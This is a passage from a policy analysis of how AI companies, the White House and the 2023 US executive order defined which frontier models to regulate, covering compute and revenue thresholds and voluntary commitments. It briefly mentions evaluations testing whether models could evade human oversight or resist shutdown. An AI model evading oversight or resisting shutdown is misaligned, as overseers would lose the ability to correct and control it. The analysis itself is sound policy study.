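A year after Amodei recommended restraining developers before harm occurred, Anthropic was more cautious about California's attempt to regulate large models. In July 2024 it told the state's lawmakers that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended it to focus on holding developers responsible for catastrophes that occurred, and to greatly limit the state's power to enforce precautions beforehand.

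Lawmakers weakened the bill in August. On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter opposing it, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Amodei explained Anthropic's general approach in 2023 and 2024 in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that the company could foresee that AI might help produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but was less sure what form the risks would take or how to test for them. By his account, Anthropic decided that "the right approach at that time was transparency" because a law written too early might impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Developers would disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, and legislators could use the evidence to write better laws later.

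This argument is sensible, and it agrees with what Anthropic said in 2023 about the immaturity of testing. It fits less well with Amodei's testimony, in which he acknowledged that immaturity but still asked for compulsory tests. Either he had since changed his mind or the later account simplifies what happened.

In 2025, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US Senate was considering, and called for a national disclosure rule instead. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that the rule would apply to "developers of the most capable models", who would publish their testing methods, steps to reduce risk and criteria for release. Amodei noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing such policies voluntarily. The rule would therefore have required little new from the leading companies, but it would have prevented them from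 quietly ending these practices.

Anthropic later supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, more than two years after suggesting 10^26 operations as a stopgap, it called the bill's identical threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that the most pro-regulatory state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. If companies influenced these laws, their influence may be easier to find in the duties the laws impose than in their definitions of regulated models.

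### A lower compute figure and a financial threshold

Anthropic asked for stricter rules in June 2026. Amodei attributed the change to recent evidence of danger, above all from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown AI posed real cybersecurity risks. He now wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties for models above a compute threshold, and government power to block or reverse a release.

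The details are in the company's *Advanced AI Framework*. Anthropic (2026) proposed to cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models requiring more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute figure, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of the one from 2023. Anthropic said only that the criteria reflected its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. But the reduction is roughly consistent with Amodei's 2023 testimony that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 operations to 1.25×10^25 in three years.

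Lowering a compute threshold can only bring in more developers, but requiring them to meet a financial threshold as well can only exclude some. The number that remain depends mostly on the condition that is harder to satisfy, which here is clearly the financial one.

A training run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly $45 million on Nvidia A100 chips, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. At 40% of its rated speed, an A100 performs about 4.5×10^17 operations an hour, so the run would take some 22 million chip-hours. Newer chips can do it for less. A start-up could pay for such a run and still spend far less than $1 billion a year on research.

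These invented developers show how the two definitions differ:

| Developer | Largest training run | AI revenue | AI research spending | Above 10^26? | Covered in 2026 proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 3×10^26 | $5 billion | $8 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Large company with an efficient model | 4×10^25 | $2 billion | $3 billion | No | Yes |
| Well-funded start-up | 4×10^25 | $50 million | $400 million | No | No |
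| Start-up that bets everything on one run | 2×10^26 | $50 million | $700 million | Yes | No |

The lower compute figure covers the large company with an efficient model. The financial threshold excludes both start-ups, including one that the 2023 figure would have covered.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* also concluded that the criteria would capture only a few developers. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of US state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED was less sure, because building a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars and a handful of promising start-ups could arguably qualify. But a start-up that spends $1 billion a year on research can probably afford an auditor.

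The more serious drawback of the financial threshold is that it would exempt a dangerous model from a developer that falls below it. In 2023 Anthropic said that capabilities are what make models "(of any size)" dangerous, and a developer's revenue is an even weaker indicator of capabilities than compute is. The framework describes covered models as those capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but its criteria are based on operations and dollars. Anthropic wrote that a capability threshold "may make sense" over time, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

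For the developers it covers, the proposal is broader than the 2023 registry, which would have listed individual training runs. Every six months, a developer would publish a risk report on all the models it offers to outsiders, including small and older ones, and on any substantially riskier models it uses internally. The developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

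Anthropic was less definite about the power to block models and offered legislators a range of options. In one, an agency would have to go to court to block a model. In another, it could act only on specified violations, such as a missing report or an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of a model's risk.

Anthropic's proposal would clearly cover Anthropic itself, and its narrow scope now exempted smaller competitors rather than Anthropic's own products. A company hoping to use regulation to keep those competitors out would want the opposite. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state laws unless a federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

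### The November outline

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published a further outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that Democrats were about to take control of both houses of Congress, where AI legislation had largely stalled.

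The speed limits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors in a repeating cycle. A fixed number of operations would be a poor way to apply them, because a model trained with modest compute might still contribute heavily to building the next one. Someone would have to decide how much of that contribution to allow.

Embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's, could help with that decision. Anthropic had already begun working with some voluntarily. Such evaluators could follow a model's test results during training, so they would have less need for the rough proxy Anthropic had suggested in 2023.

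## Microsoft, Google, IBM and Meta: licences, existing regulators or rules on uses

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted special rules for the most advanced models, but differed over how to identify them. Microsoft joined OpenAI in asking for licences, while Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. IBM wanted rules based on what people used AI for, regardless of the model. Meta released Llama 2 in July and welcomed the White House commitments three days later, but did not propose a definition of regulated models in its statement about them.

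### Microsoft: licences for models and data centres

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published nine days after Altman asked the Senate for licences, endorsed his request and called for a new regulator to issue them. It divided AI into three main layers: the applications people use, the models behind them, and the data centres that train and run the models. Microsoft thought existing law was mostly enough for applications. For example, a bank that may not discriminate when granting mortgages still may not do so when it uses AI to decide. Microsoft thought models and data centres needed new laws.

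The model licences would apply to a "small number" of models with very advanced capabilities. Microsoft called training compute "one tractable proxy" for identifying them, but an imperfect one that was unlikely to last, because better algorithms and new designs would let developers do more with fewer operations. It thought a capability threshold would last longer but be harder to write, because it would have to identify models with high ability in areas that matter for safety and security, or with abilities so new that people needed to understand them before going further. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold, as the best option available, and turning it into a capability threshold "in short order". It did not propose a specific number of operations.

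Anthropic recommended a similar sequence in June, but mainly for registration and audits. Microsoft proposed it for licences, where a badly chosen threshold does more damage.

Microsoft was unclear about whether GPT-4 would need a licence. It wrote that the aim was not to regulate the "rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". It also reported that the Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them not capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. Both statements suggest that GPT-4 would be exempt. But Microsoft also used GPT-4 as its example of a highly capable foundation model, referred to "today's highly capable AI models", and placed GPT-4 in the layer of its diagram where developers would have to meet safety requirements before release. On a plain reading, these passages put GPT-4 in the licensed group. Two months later,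 OpenAI's Makanju instead set the threshold just above GPT-4.

Microsoft left the choice of a compute threshold to governments and offered its expertise to help them make it. On Epoch AI's rough estimate, GPT-4 would probably have needed a licence with a threshold of 10^25 operations, but not with one of 10^26.

Microsoft drew on its experience with large models to argue for licensing. It said that some abilities had surprised developers, who could not have observed them in smaller models, and that developers sometimes learned a model's limits only from controlled releases to users. Microsoft said the leading American companies had held themselves to high standards so far, but it did not want society to depend on "good judgment and self-restraint alone", since other developers might be careless or malicious.

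A licensee might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks, and have its own staff and outsiders test the model. It would also monitor the model after release. By Microsoft's account, this monitoring is essential because a test before release can't catch an ability that only users discover.

Like OpenAI, Microsoft also wanted data centre operators to need a licence, and it described this part in more detail. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and possibly comply with export controls. In sensitive cases they would check who was using a model, much as banks check their customers. They might also have to report any use of their chips that looked like a large training run.

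Compute therefore had a second role in the plan. A data centre operator can't see how capable a customer's model will be, but it knows how many chips the customer is renting and for how long. Ten thousand A100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed perform about 7.5×10^23 operations a week, so a run of 10^25 operations would occupy them for about three months, which would be hard to overlook. Data centres would probably have kept counting operations even after the government had moved to a capability threshold for models.

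Licences for data centres could also help the largest cloud companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over many customers. Microsoft wrote that developers could choose from several licensed providers, or run their own data centres if these met the standards.

Microsoft did not explain how an open-weight model could comply with its plan. Powerful models would run in licensed data centres and their developers would monitor them after release, but a developer can't ensure either for a model that anyone can download. The plan might have amounted to a ban on open weights above the threshold, though Microsoft did not describe it that way.

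Some of Microsoft's other proposals did not depend on a model's size. It wanted "safety brakes", which would let people stop or override AI systems that control infrastructure such as power grids. It also suggested an executive order, with no compute threshold, under which companies selling AI to the government for critical decisions would declare that they followed the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September the company's president, Smith (2023), told senators that the framework by Blumenthal and Hawley included many of Microsoft's principles.

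### Google: regulators that already exist

Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2023, asked governments to have each regulator explain how its existing powers applied to AI. The strictest duties would fall on "high-risk AI systems", defined as those intended for applications that pose a material risk of significantly harming people or property, or of cutting off access to essential services. Providers would document their systems' intended uses, unsuitable uses and known risks. Independent experts would assess the risks, but Google would have allowed them to work for the provider, whereas Altman had asked the Senate for audits by outsiders.

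Google took the same approach in its NTIA comment in June. It supported what it called a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a central agency such as NIST would give technical guidance to the regulators of medicine, finance, transport and other sectors, and they would apply it in their own fields. Google favoured this "rather than a 'Department of A.I.'", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*.

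The best argument for relying on existing regulators is that the harm from an AI error depends on where it happens. A regulator that has spent decades on aircraft knows which errors cause crashes. A new AI agency would have to learn this for every industry at once or write rules too general to fit any of them. Microsoft agreed that existing regulators should oversee applications, and it approvingly quoted Google's agenda on the need for regulators to update their oversight. The two companies disagreed about whether the most advanced models also needed a new agency.

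Google left open the possibility of rules for particular models. Its agenda asked governments to "consider thresholds (e.g., size, capability)" at which AI systems may present novel risks and need additional oversight. Google made this request in a list about safety research and did not propose a specific number or duty. "Size" could mean either parameters or training compute.

Google does not seem to have developed the idea in its NTIA comment. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* summarises the comment without mentioning any threshold. NTIA's report on the consultation gave OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as examples of commenters who wanted extra scrutiny for highly capable models or advance notice of large training runs. It cited Google for the hub-and-spoke model instead. Opposing a new agency also does not mean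 opposing every licence, since an existing regulator could issue one.

The word "intended" weakens Google's definition. People will describe their symptoms to a general chatbot even though it is not intended for diagnosing illness, and even if its developer lists diagnosis as an unsuitable use. The definition would cover a hospital that built the same model into a diagnostic tool, but it might not cover the chatbot's developer.

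NIST has no power to enforce rules, as the Washington Examiner pointed out, but this is less of a problem because sector regulators would do the enforcing under Google's plan. Dangers that belong to no single sector are harder to deal with. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it isn't obvious which regulator should examine it before release. NTIA concluded that foundation models carry risks across sectors and that not every sector's regulator has enough expertise. Google had asked for regular reports on gaps in regulators' capacity, which would at least have revealed the problem.

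Google also acknowledged that rules aimed at the riskiest applications can deter innovation in the most valuable ones. Medical applications are presumably among both the riskiest and the most valuable.

Google later moved towards a dedicated body for advanced models. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, which would promote safety standards and verify that companies had security practices and incident plans before they released frontier models. Industry would fund the organisation and a federal agency would supervise it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. That article objects that by separating frontier AI from the rest, Google was helping to decide which harms lawmakers pay attention to. The same objection could apply to OpenAI's and Microsoft's 2023 proposals.

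### IBM: rules for uses

IBM's Christina Montgomery testified beside Altman in May and asked for almost the opposite. She told the senators that AI was "just a tool" and urged them to regulate its deployment in specific uses, "not regulating the technology itself". In the transcript by Hendrix, her "precision regulation" has four parts:

- The strongest rules apply to the uses that pose the greatest risks to people and society.
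- The government gives clear guidance on which uses, or categories of use, are inherently high-risk.
- Consumers know when they are dealing with an AI system and can ask for a real person.
- Companies assess the impact of high-risk systems, including by testing them for bias, and attest that they have done so.

Montgomery's approach did not depend on training compute, which is a strength for addressing many ordinary harms. An employer can use a small model to discriminate against applicants as easily as GPT-4, and a compute threshold high enough to single out GPT-4 would not cover the small one. Her approach would also have covered products already on sale.

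Senator Hirono objected that one general-purpose model serves countless uses. Montgomery's opening statement partly answers this. If duties follow the use, a bank and a hospital can deploy the same model and each carry out its own impact assessment, so nobody has to classify the model as a whole. This works well when a business chooses the use, but users of a public chatbot choose for themselves and may switch from a harmless use to a high-risk one within a minute. Regulators would then have to either treat the chatbot as high-risk because of what it might be used for, which is close to regulating the model, or leave it with little more than the duty to tell people that it is an AI.

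Rules on uses also depend on someone disclosing the use, as an employer does when it files an impact assessment for its hiring software. A person planning a biological attack won't disclose it. Criminal law can punish the attacker afterwards, but by then they have already used the model. Testing for this kind of danger therefore has to happen before release, and only the developer is in a position to arrange that.

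IBM and Microsoft disagreed most deeply about whether regulation could wait until someone put a model to a risky use. IBM's Montgomery said that AI systems "are within our control today", and that the solutions were too. If so, waiting makes sense. Microsoft expected later models to bring surprises and wanted a regulator in place before those models arrived, though it did not claim that GPT-4 was out of control.

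### Meta: openness without a definition

In the Llama 2 paper, Meta researchers argued that releasing such models openly would be a net benefit to society if developers did it safely. They expected outside researchers and programmers to help improve the models, and small businesses to gain access to technology they couldn't afford to build.

Three days after releasing the model, Meta joined the White House commitments. Microsoft and Google also joined, but IBM did not. In a statement quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, called the commitments "an important first step" towards responsible guardrails and an example for other governments. He said companies developing new models should be transparent about how their systems work and collaborate with government, universities and civil society.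 He did not mention licences, open weights or a threshold.

It was easy for Meta to recommend transparency because it had just published the main figures on Llama 2's training. OpenAI had withheld those figures for GPT-4, so a duty to disclose them would have burdened OpenAI more than Meta.

A licensing law like the one Microsoft proposed would have affected Meta more seriously, but probably not straight away. A compute threshold anywhere near the estimate for GPT-4 would not have covered Llama 2. If a later Llama model had been large enough to need a licence, Meta would have had to explain how it could monitor a model running on other people's computers. Clegg's statement doesn't show whether he had considered this.

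### Did each company ask for what suited it?

The table compares the positions of all six companies in 2023.

| Company | Preferred definition | Preferred duty | Would its own products of 2023 have been covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe | Registration and licensing | No, if the line was GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | Capability tests, with 10^26 operations as a stopgap | Registration, audits and outside testing | Probably not by the compute figure; possibly by disclosure duties |
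| Microsoft | Highly capable models, identified first by compute and later by capability | Licences for models and data centres | Unclear for GPT-4, which it resold, and so for the data centres running it |
| Google | Systems intended for high-risk applications; thresholds for models only to be considered | Documentation and risk assessment, under existing regulators | Only those intended for high-risk applications |
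| IBM | High-risk uses | Impact assessments, and telling people when they are dealing with AI | Yes, in high-risk uses; the duty to tell people would apply more widely |
| Meta | None in its July statement | Voluntary commitments | No compulsory rule proposed |

A company that sells access to the largest models might want a rule that spares its current products and burdens anyone trying to catch up. OpenAI's position fits this quite well, but Microsoft's fits less well because its own description of highly capable models seems to include GPT-4. In its July commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised to refer customers to OpenAI's test results for the OpenAI models it resold, and mentioned highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future". OpenAI would therefore have been the first to need a licence to develop a model, but Microsoft would still have needed licences to deploy the model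 and run the data centres. Google, which had its own chatbot, Bard, did not ask for licences in either its agenda or the published summaries of its comment.

Cloud computing explains even less about the companies' positions. Microsoft (2024) listed itself, Google and IBM as cloud providers, but of the three only Microsoft proposed licensing data centres. OpenAI, which rented its computers from Microsoft, made a similar proposal. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two rivals would be, because Microsoft had built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use, and in *Governing AI* it looked forward to "important forthcoming contributions" from "our colleagues at OpenAI".

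Openness matches the companies' positions better. Microsoft and OpenAI mostly relied on closed systems, while Meta and Google promoted more open ones, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024). Anthropic also kept its models closed. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all proposed special duties for advanced models, but neither Google nor Meta did. However, this comparison covers only five companies, and Google's Bard was as closed as ChatGPT.

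IBM shows why it is hard to infer a company's motives from its commercial interests, since IBM's could explain either support for licensing or opposition to it. IBM was not competing to build the largest models, so a licence for those models would have burdened its rivals and hardly affected IBM. That gave it a reason to support Altman. But it also sold AI to other businesses, which might have bought less if they expected the government to restrict the technology itself, and that gave it a reason to oppose him.

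## The White House commitments: models beyond the current frontier

By July 2023 Microsoft had asked for licences, Google had argued for relying on existing regulators, and Meta had proposed no definition. On 21 July all three accepted the same definition when they agreed, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI, to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*.

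Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They list OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of models a new one would have to beat. This exempts leading products of four of the seven companies by name.

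### What the clause limits

Five of the eight commitments contain the words "in scope" or "within scope".

| Commitment | Limited by the clause? | Parts without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Yes, to major public releases in scope | Research on testing methods |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | No | All of it |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | Yes | None |
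| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Yes | Possibly the option of adding AI systems to an existing reward programme |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Yes | Work on a shared technical framework |
| Publishing reports on capabilities, limitations and test results | Yes | None |
| Research on bias, privacy and other risks to society | No | All of it |
| Using advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | No | All of it |

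The commitments limited to models beyond the current frontier include almost everything an outsider could check against a particular product. A company could keep the other three by joining a forum, paying for research and supporting good causes, without changing any model it sold.

One odd result was that the commitment on protecting weights (a model's trained parameters) did not require OpenAI to guard GPT-4's unreleased weights, because GPT-4 was not in scope. This probably made little practical difference. Tim Fist pointed out in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that training such a model costs tens of millions of dollars, so companies had a financial reason to protect the weights anyway.

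The marking commitment is also limited to audio and visual content from systems introduced after the company has developed a way to mark it. Fist's colleague Caleb Withers called leaving out text a missed opportunity, since the most powerful systems at the time mostly produced text.

The White House's public fact sheet, which CNAS reprinted, left out the scope clause. In the fact sheet, the companies commit to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their ...". Anyone who read only that version would have expected the tests to cover every new product.

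### More powerful by what measure?

The clause contains no number and no measure of power. A new model might write better code than GPT-4 but know less biology. The word "overall" suggests an average, but the companies and the White House did not settle which abilities it includes or how much each counts. They also set no minimum margin, so a very slight improvement on GPT-4 might be enough.

An average is also a poor match for the duties, because the red-teaming commitment is mostly about specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model that was mediocre at most things but unusually good at designing toxins would be out of scope, even though someone ought to test it.

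In practice, each company would decide for itself whether its model was in scope. It could compare a finished model with those the clause refers to, because they have been released and a developer can usually pay to access and test them. But the duty to protect weights also matters during training, before this comparison is possible, so a cautious company would have to protect the weights of any model that might turn out to be in scope.

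The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that breaking a public promise could expose a company to action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. However, a company accused of skipping a test could reply that its model was not "overall more powerful" than its rivals, and the commission would have no agreed measure to prove otherwise.

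### Does the frontier move?

"Current" could mean July 2023, when the companies signed, or the time when a company applies the clause to a new model. The named examples favour the first reading, since a list of 2023 models would soon be out of date under the second. But they are only examples, and an industry's frontier normally moves.

Suppose a single scale could measure a model's power, and GPT-4, the best released model in July 2023, scored 100. In July 2024, the leading developer releases a model that scores 130. A year later, a second developer releases one that also scores 130.

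If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the second developer's model is in scope, because 130 is more than 100. The developer has to red-team it, publish a report on it and reward people who report its flaws. If the frontier moves, it now stands at 130, and the second developer has only matched it. None of the five limited commitments then applies to its model, even though the leader had to keep all five for a model with the same abilities.

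The moving frontier is reasonable in that by July 2025 the public has used the leader's model for a year, so many of the surprises have presumably been found, and a second model with the same abilities should bring fewer. But each developer builds its own safeguards, so tests of how reliably the leader's model refuses dangerous requests don't show how the second developer's model will respond, and it might refuse hardly any.

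If the frontier is fixed at its 2023 level, the commitments eventually become a minimum standard for most new general-purpose models from the companies that signed. That is a much broader promise than the companies seemed to be making at the time, though it may be good for the public.

The ambiguity has mattered more over time. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the commitments survived the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered reviews of new models, but Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the reviews "nominally voluntary", so they would hardly count as such regulations.

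### Who wrote the clause?

The White House ran the process. Meta's Nick Clegg called it "White House-led" in a statement that FedScoop published, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* described it as "coordinated by the White House". Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff for policy, with leading the government-wide effort that produced the commitments.

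In April 2023 Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, discussed cybersecurity with executives from several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and urged them to consider watermarking. On 4 May the White House hosted the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it later held another meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. According to ExecutiveGov, OpenAI drafted its memo supporting licences after the May meeting, and in it also offered to host outside red-teaming. The White House consulted 20 other countries on the commitments before announcing them.

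The watermarking commitment can therefore be traced to a request from the government. None of these accounts identifies who proposed the scope clause, however, and no earlier draft of the commitments seems to be public.

The clause resembles what OpenAI had been requesting since May, which is some evidence of the company's influence. But the White House also had practical reasons to want it. Fist thought that getting voluntary commitments from the makers of narrower systems would be "near impossible" because there were too many of them. The seven companies included most of those with the skills and computers to build a frontier model.

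A New York Times story carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, described the agreed rules as largely "the lowest common denominator". A clause that exempted every released model would have been easy for all seven companies to accept, whoever wrote it.

Smaller developers seem to have had little part in the July agreement. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) reported a complaint from Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, that "the newcomers don't have a say". But the newcomers took on no duties either, because the commitments applied only to companies that signed them.

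### Different wording in September

Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Instead of accepting the July definition, they agreed to commitments that cover models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", as set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

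The likely reason is that most of the eight were not about to overtake GPT-4. Under the July wording, they could have signed without ever having to test anything. The new wording required a company to test its next big improvement, however far behind the leaders it was. The definition makes little sense for a company with no model of its own, and Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely did not develop models.

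The White House also softened the duties. Companies now had to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only as far as privacy law and contracts allowed. A new sentence in the introduction recognised that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI. The second group thus accepted coverage of weaker models in return for somewhat more flexible duties.

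Like the July clause, the September clause uses the word "current" and gives no measure of power. The White House did not specify in the September text whether the first seven companies had switched to the new definition.

### The Frontier Model Forum's two definitions

On 26 July, five days after signing the commitments, the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum published their own definition. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* defines a frontier model as a large model that can handle many kinds of task and is more capable than "the most advanced existing models". This definition closely resembles the White House clause and is just as unclear about dates and how to measure capability.

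The founders used this definition to decide who could join, since members had to develop and deploy frontier models. Read literally, it excluded every company, because GPT-4 and its rivals were the most advanced existing models and nobody had yet deployed one that exceeded them. The founders obviously meant companies working at the frontier. The imprecise wording mattered little in a membership rule, but it would create a loophole in a law.

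The Frontier Model Forum has since fixed much of this with its 12-month rule, which compares a new model only with those widely deployed for at least that long. The Forum's *Our mission* allows the comparison to use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. This gives the definition the measure that the White House clause lacks, although the Forum does not specify a list of tests.

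The table shows how the definitions apply to four hypothetical releases, again with GPT-4 set at 100. The results depend on assuming that every released model is widely deployed and that "current" in the September wording means current at the time of release.

| New model | Score | July clause, fixed frontier | July clause, moving frontier | September clause | Forum's later definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
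| Leader's best model, July 2024 | 130 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leader's cheaper model, January 2025 | 110 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Second developer's model, July 2025 (its previous best scored 90) | 130 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Start-up's model, July 2025 (its previous best scored 40) | 60 | No | No | Yes | No |

The second developer's model narrowly misses the Forum's definition. It would have qualified if it had been released a month earlier, when the leader's model had been on the market for less than 12 months.

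The Forum says it made the later definition broad on purpose, to bring in more organisations that could contribute to its work. That is a good reason for a membership rule, but it makes the definition weak evidence of what the companies would accept in a regulation. A company may be much less willing to have its model called a frontier model when the label brings legal duties than when it brings membership.

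### Approval for the focus, doubts about the gaps

Fist called frontier models an important category to regulate. He cited *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, which two CNAS researchers had helped write, so his approval was not entirely independent. But he warned that the clause left out every model no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too.

Withers gave two examples that show why this matters, though he did not present them as criticism of the clause. Researchers had turned an AI tool for discovering medicines into one that found thousands of potential chemical weapons. Others had built a system on GPT-4 that could plan and carry out scientific experiments, including some that involved synthesising chemical weapons. The medicine tool was too narrow to be in scope, and GPT-4 was listed as exempt.

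The exemption also was not based on a government finding that the existing models were safe. The White House admitted that it had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*. Arati Prabhakar, the director of its science and technology office, called this "a bad place to be in".

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, thought the announcement notable for explicitly targeting frontier models. They were mainly concerned about what companies would do with a model once it was in scope. The commitments did not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. As written, they allowed a company to find a serious danger, describe it in a public report and release the model anyway.

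Ee and O'Brien also found no guidance on when a company should make a model's weights public. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this omission "a gaping hole". After Meta released Llama 2, an uncensored version of one of its variants appeared online within a day. Scharre's objection would apply even under a much wider definition, because the commitments let a company publish the weights of an in-scope model.

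### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its model, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

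OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta scored 66.7% and IBM 53.3%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the dangers listed in the commitments.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had not promised to provide any, apart from their commitment to publish reports. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but many got full marks because they made no audio or image models.

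Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers scored the company's flagship at the end of 2024, without trying to work out which models were more powerful than the frontier. They reasoned that the September clause referred to each company's most advanced model and that the July clause named several flagships. This sensibly made the companies comparable, but the July clause named those flagships to exclude them. If the frontier moves, a July signatory whose flagship was behind the leader's could lose points for not doing something it had never promised.

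The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. On the day of the announcement, experts had told The New York Times that the companies were already doing much of what they promised.

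## How 10^26 operations came to be in the US executive order

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models beyond the current frontier. President Biden's executive order of 30 October applied a numerical threshold to much the same idea, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic had suggested that figure in June for a register of large training runs.

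Anthropic is the most obvious possible source of the 10^26 figure, but a research paper also used it in July, and a think tank whose president had a role at Anthropic helped to draft the order. The drafters could also have arrived at 10^26 independently if they wanted a round number a little above GPT-4's training compute.

### What section 4.2 required

The Biden Administration's order set reporting requirements for "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. A model with the underlying ability meets the definition regardless of its safeguards, even if it refuses 99% of dangerous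 requests.

This is mostly a capability threshold, so a developer can't apply it with confidence before training. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied its own until the department did so:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins, more than 10^23 operations
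- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, on machines in one data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing these models or showed an intent to. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected them, and say who held the model's weights and how they kept them secure. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, but their models did not have to pass any test. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote guidance on that testing, companies had to supply only the results of tests they had already chosen to run on certain dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication. Anyone who owned or acquired a large enough computing cluster had to report its location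 and total computing power.

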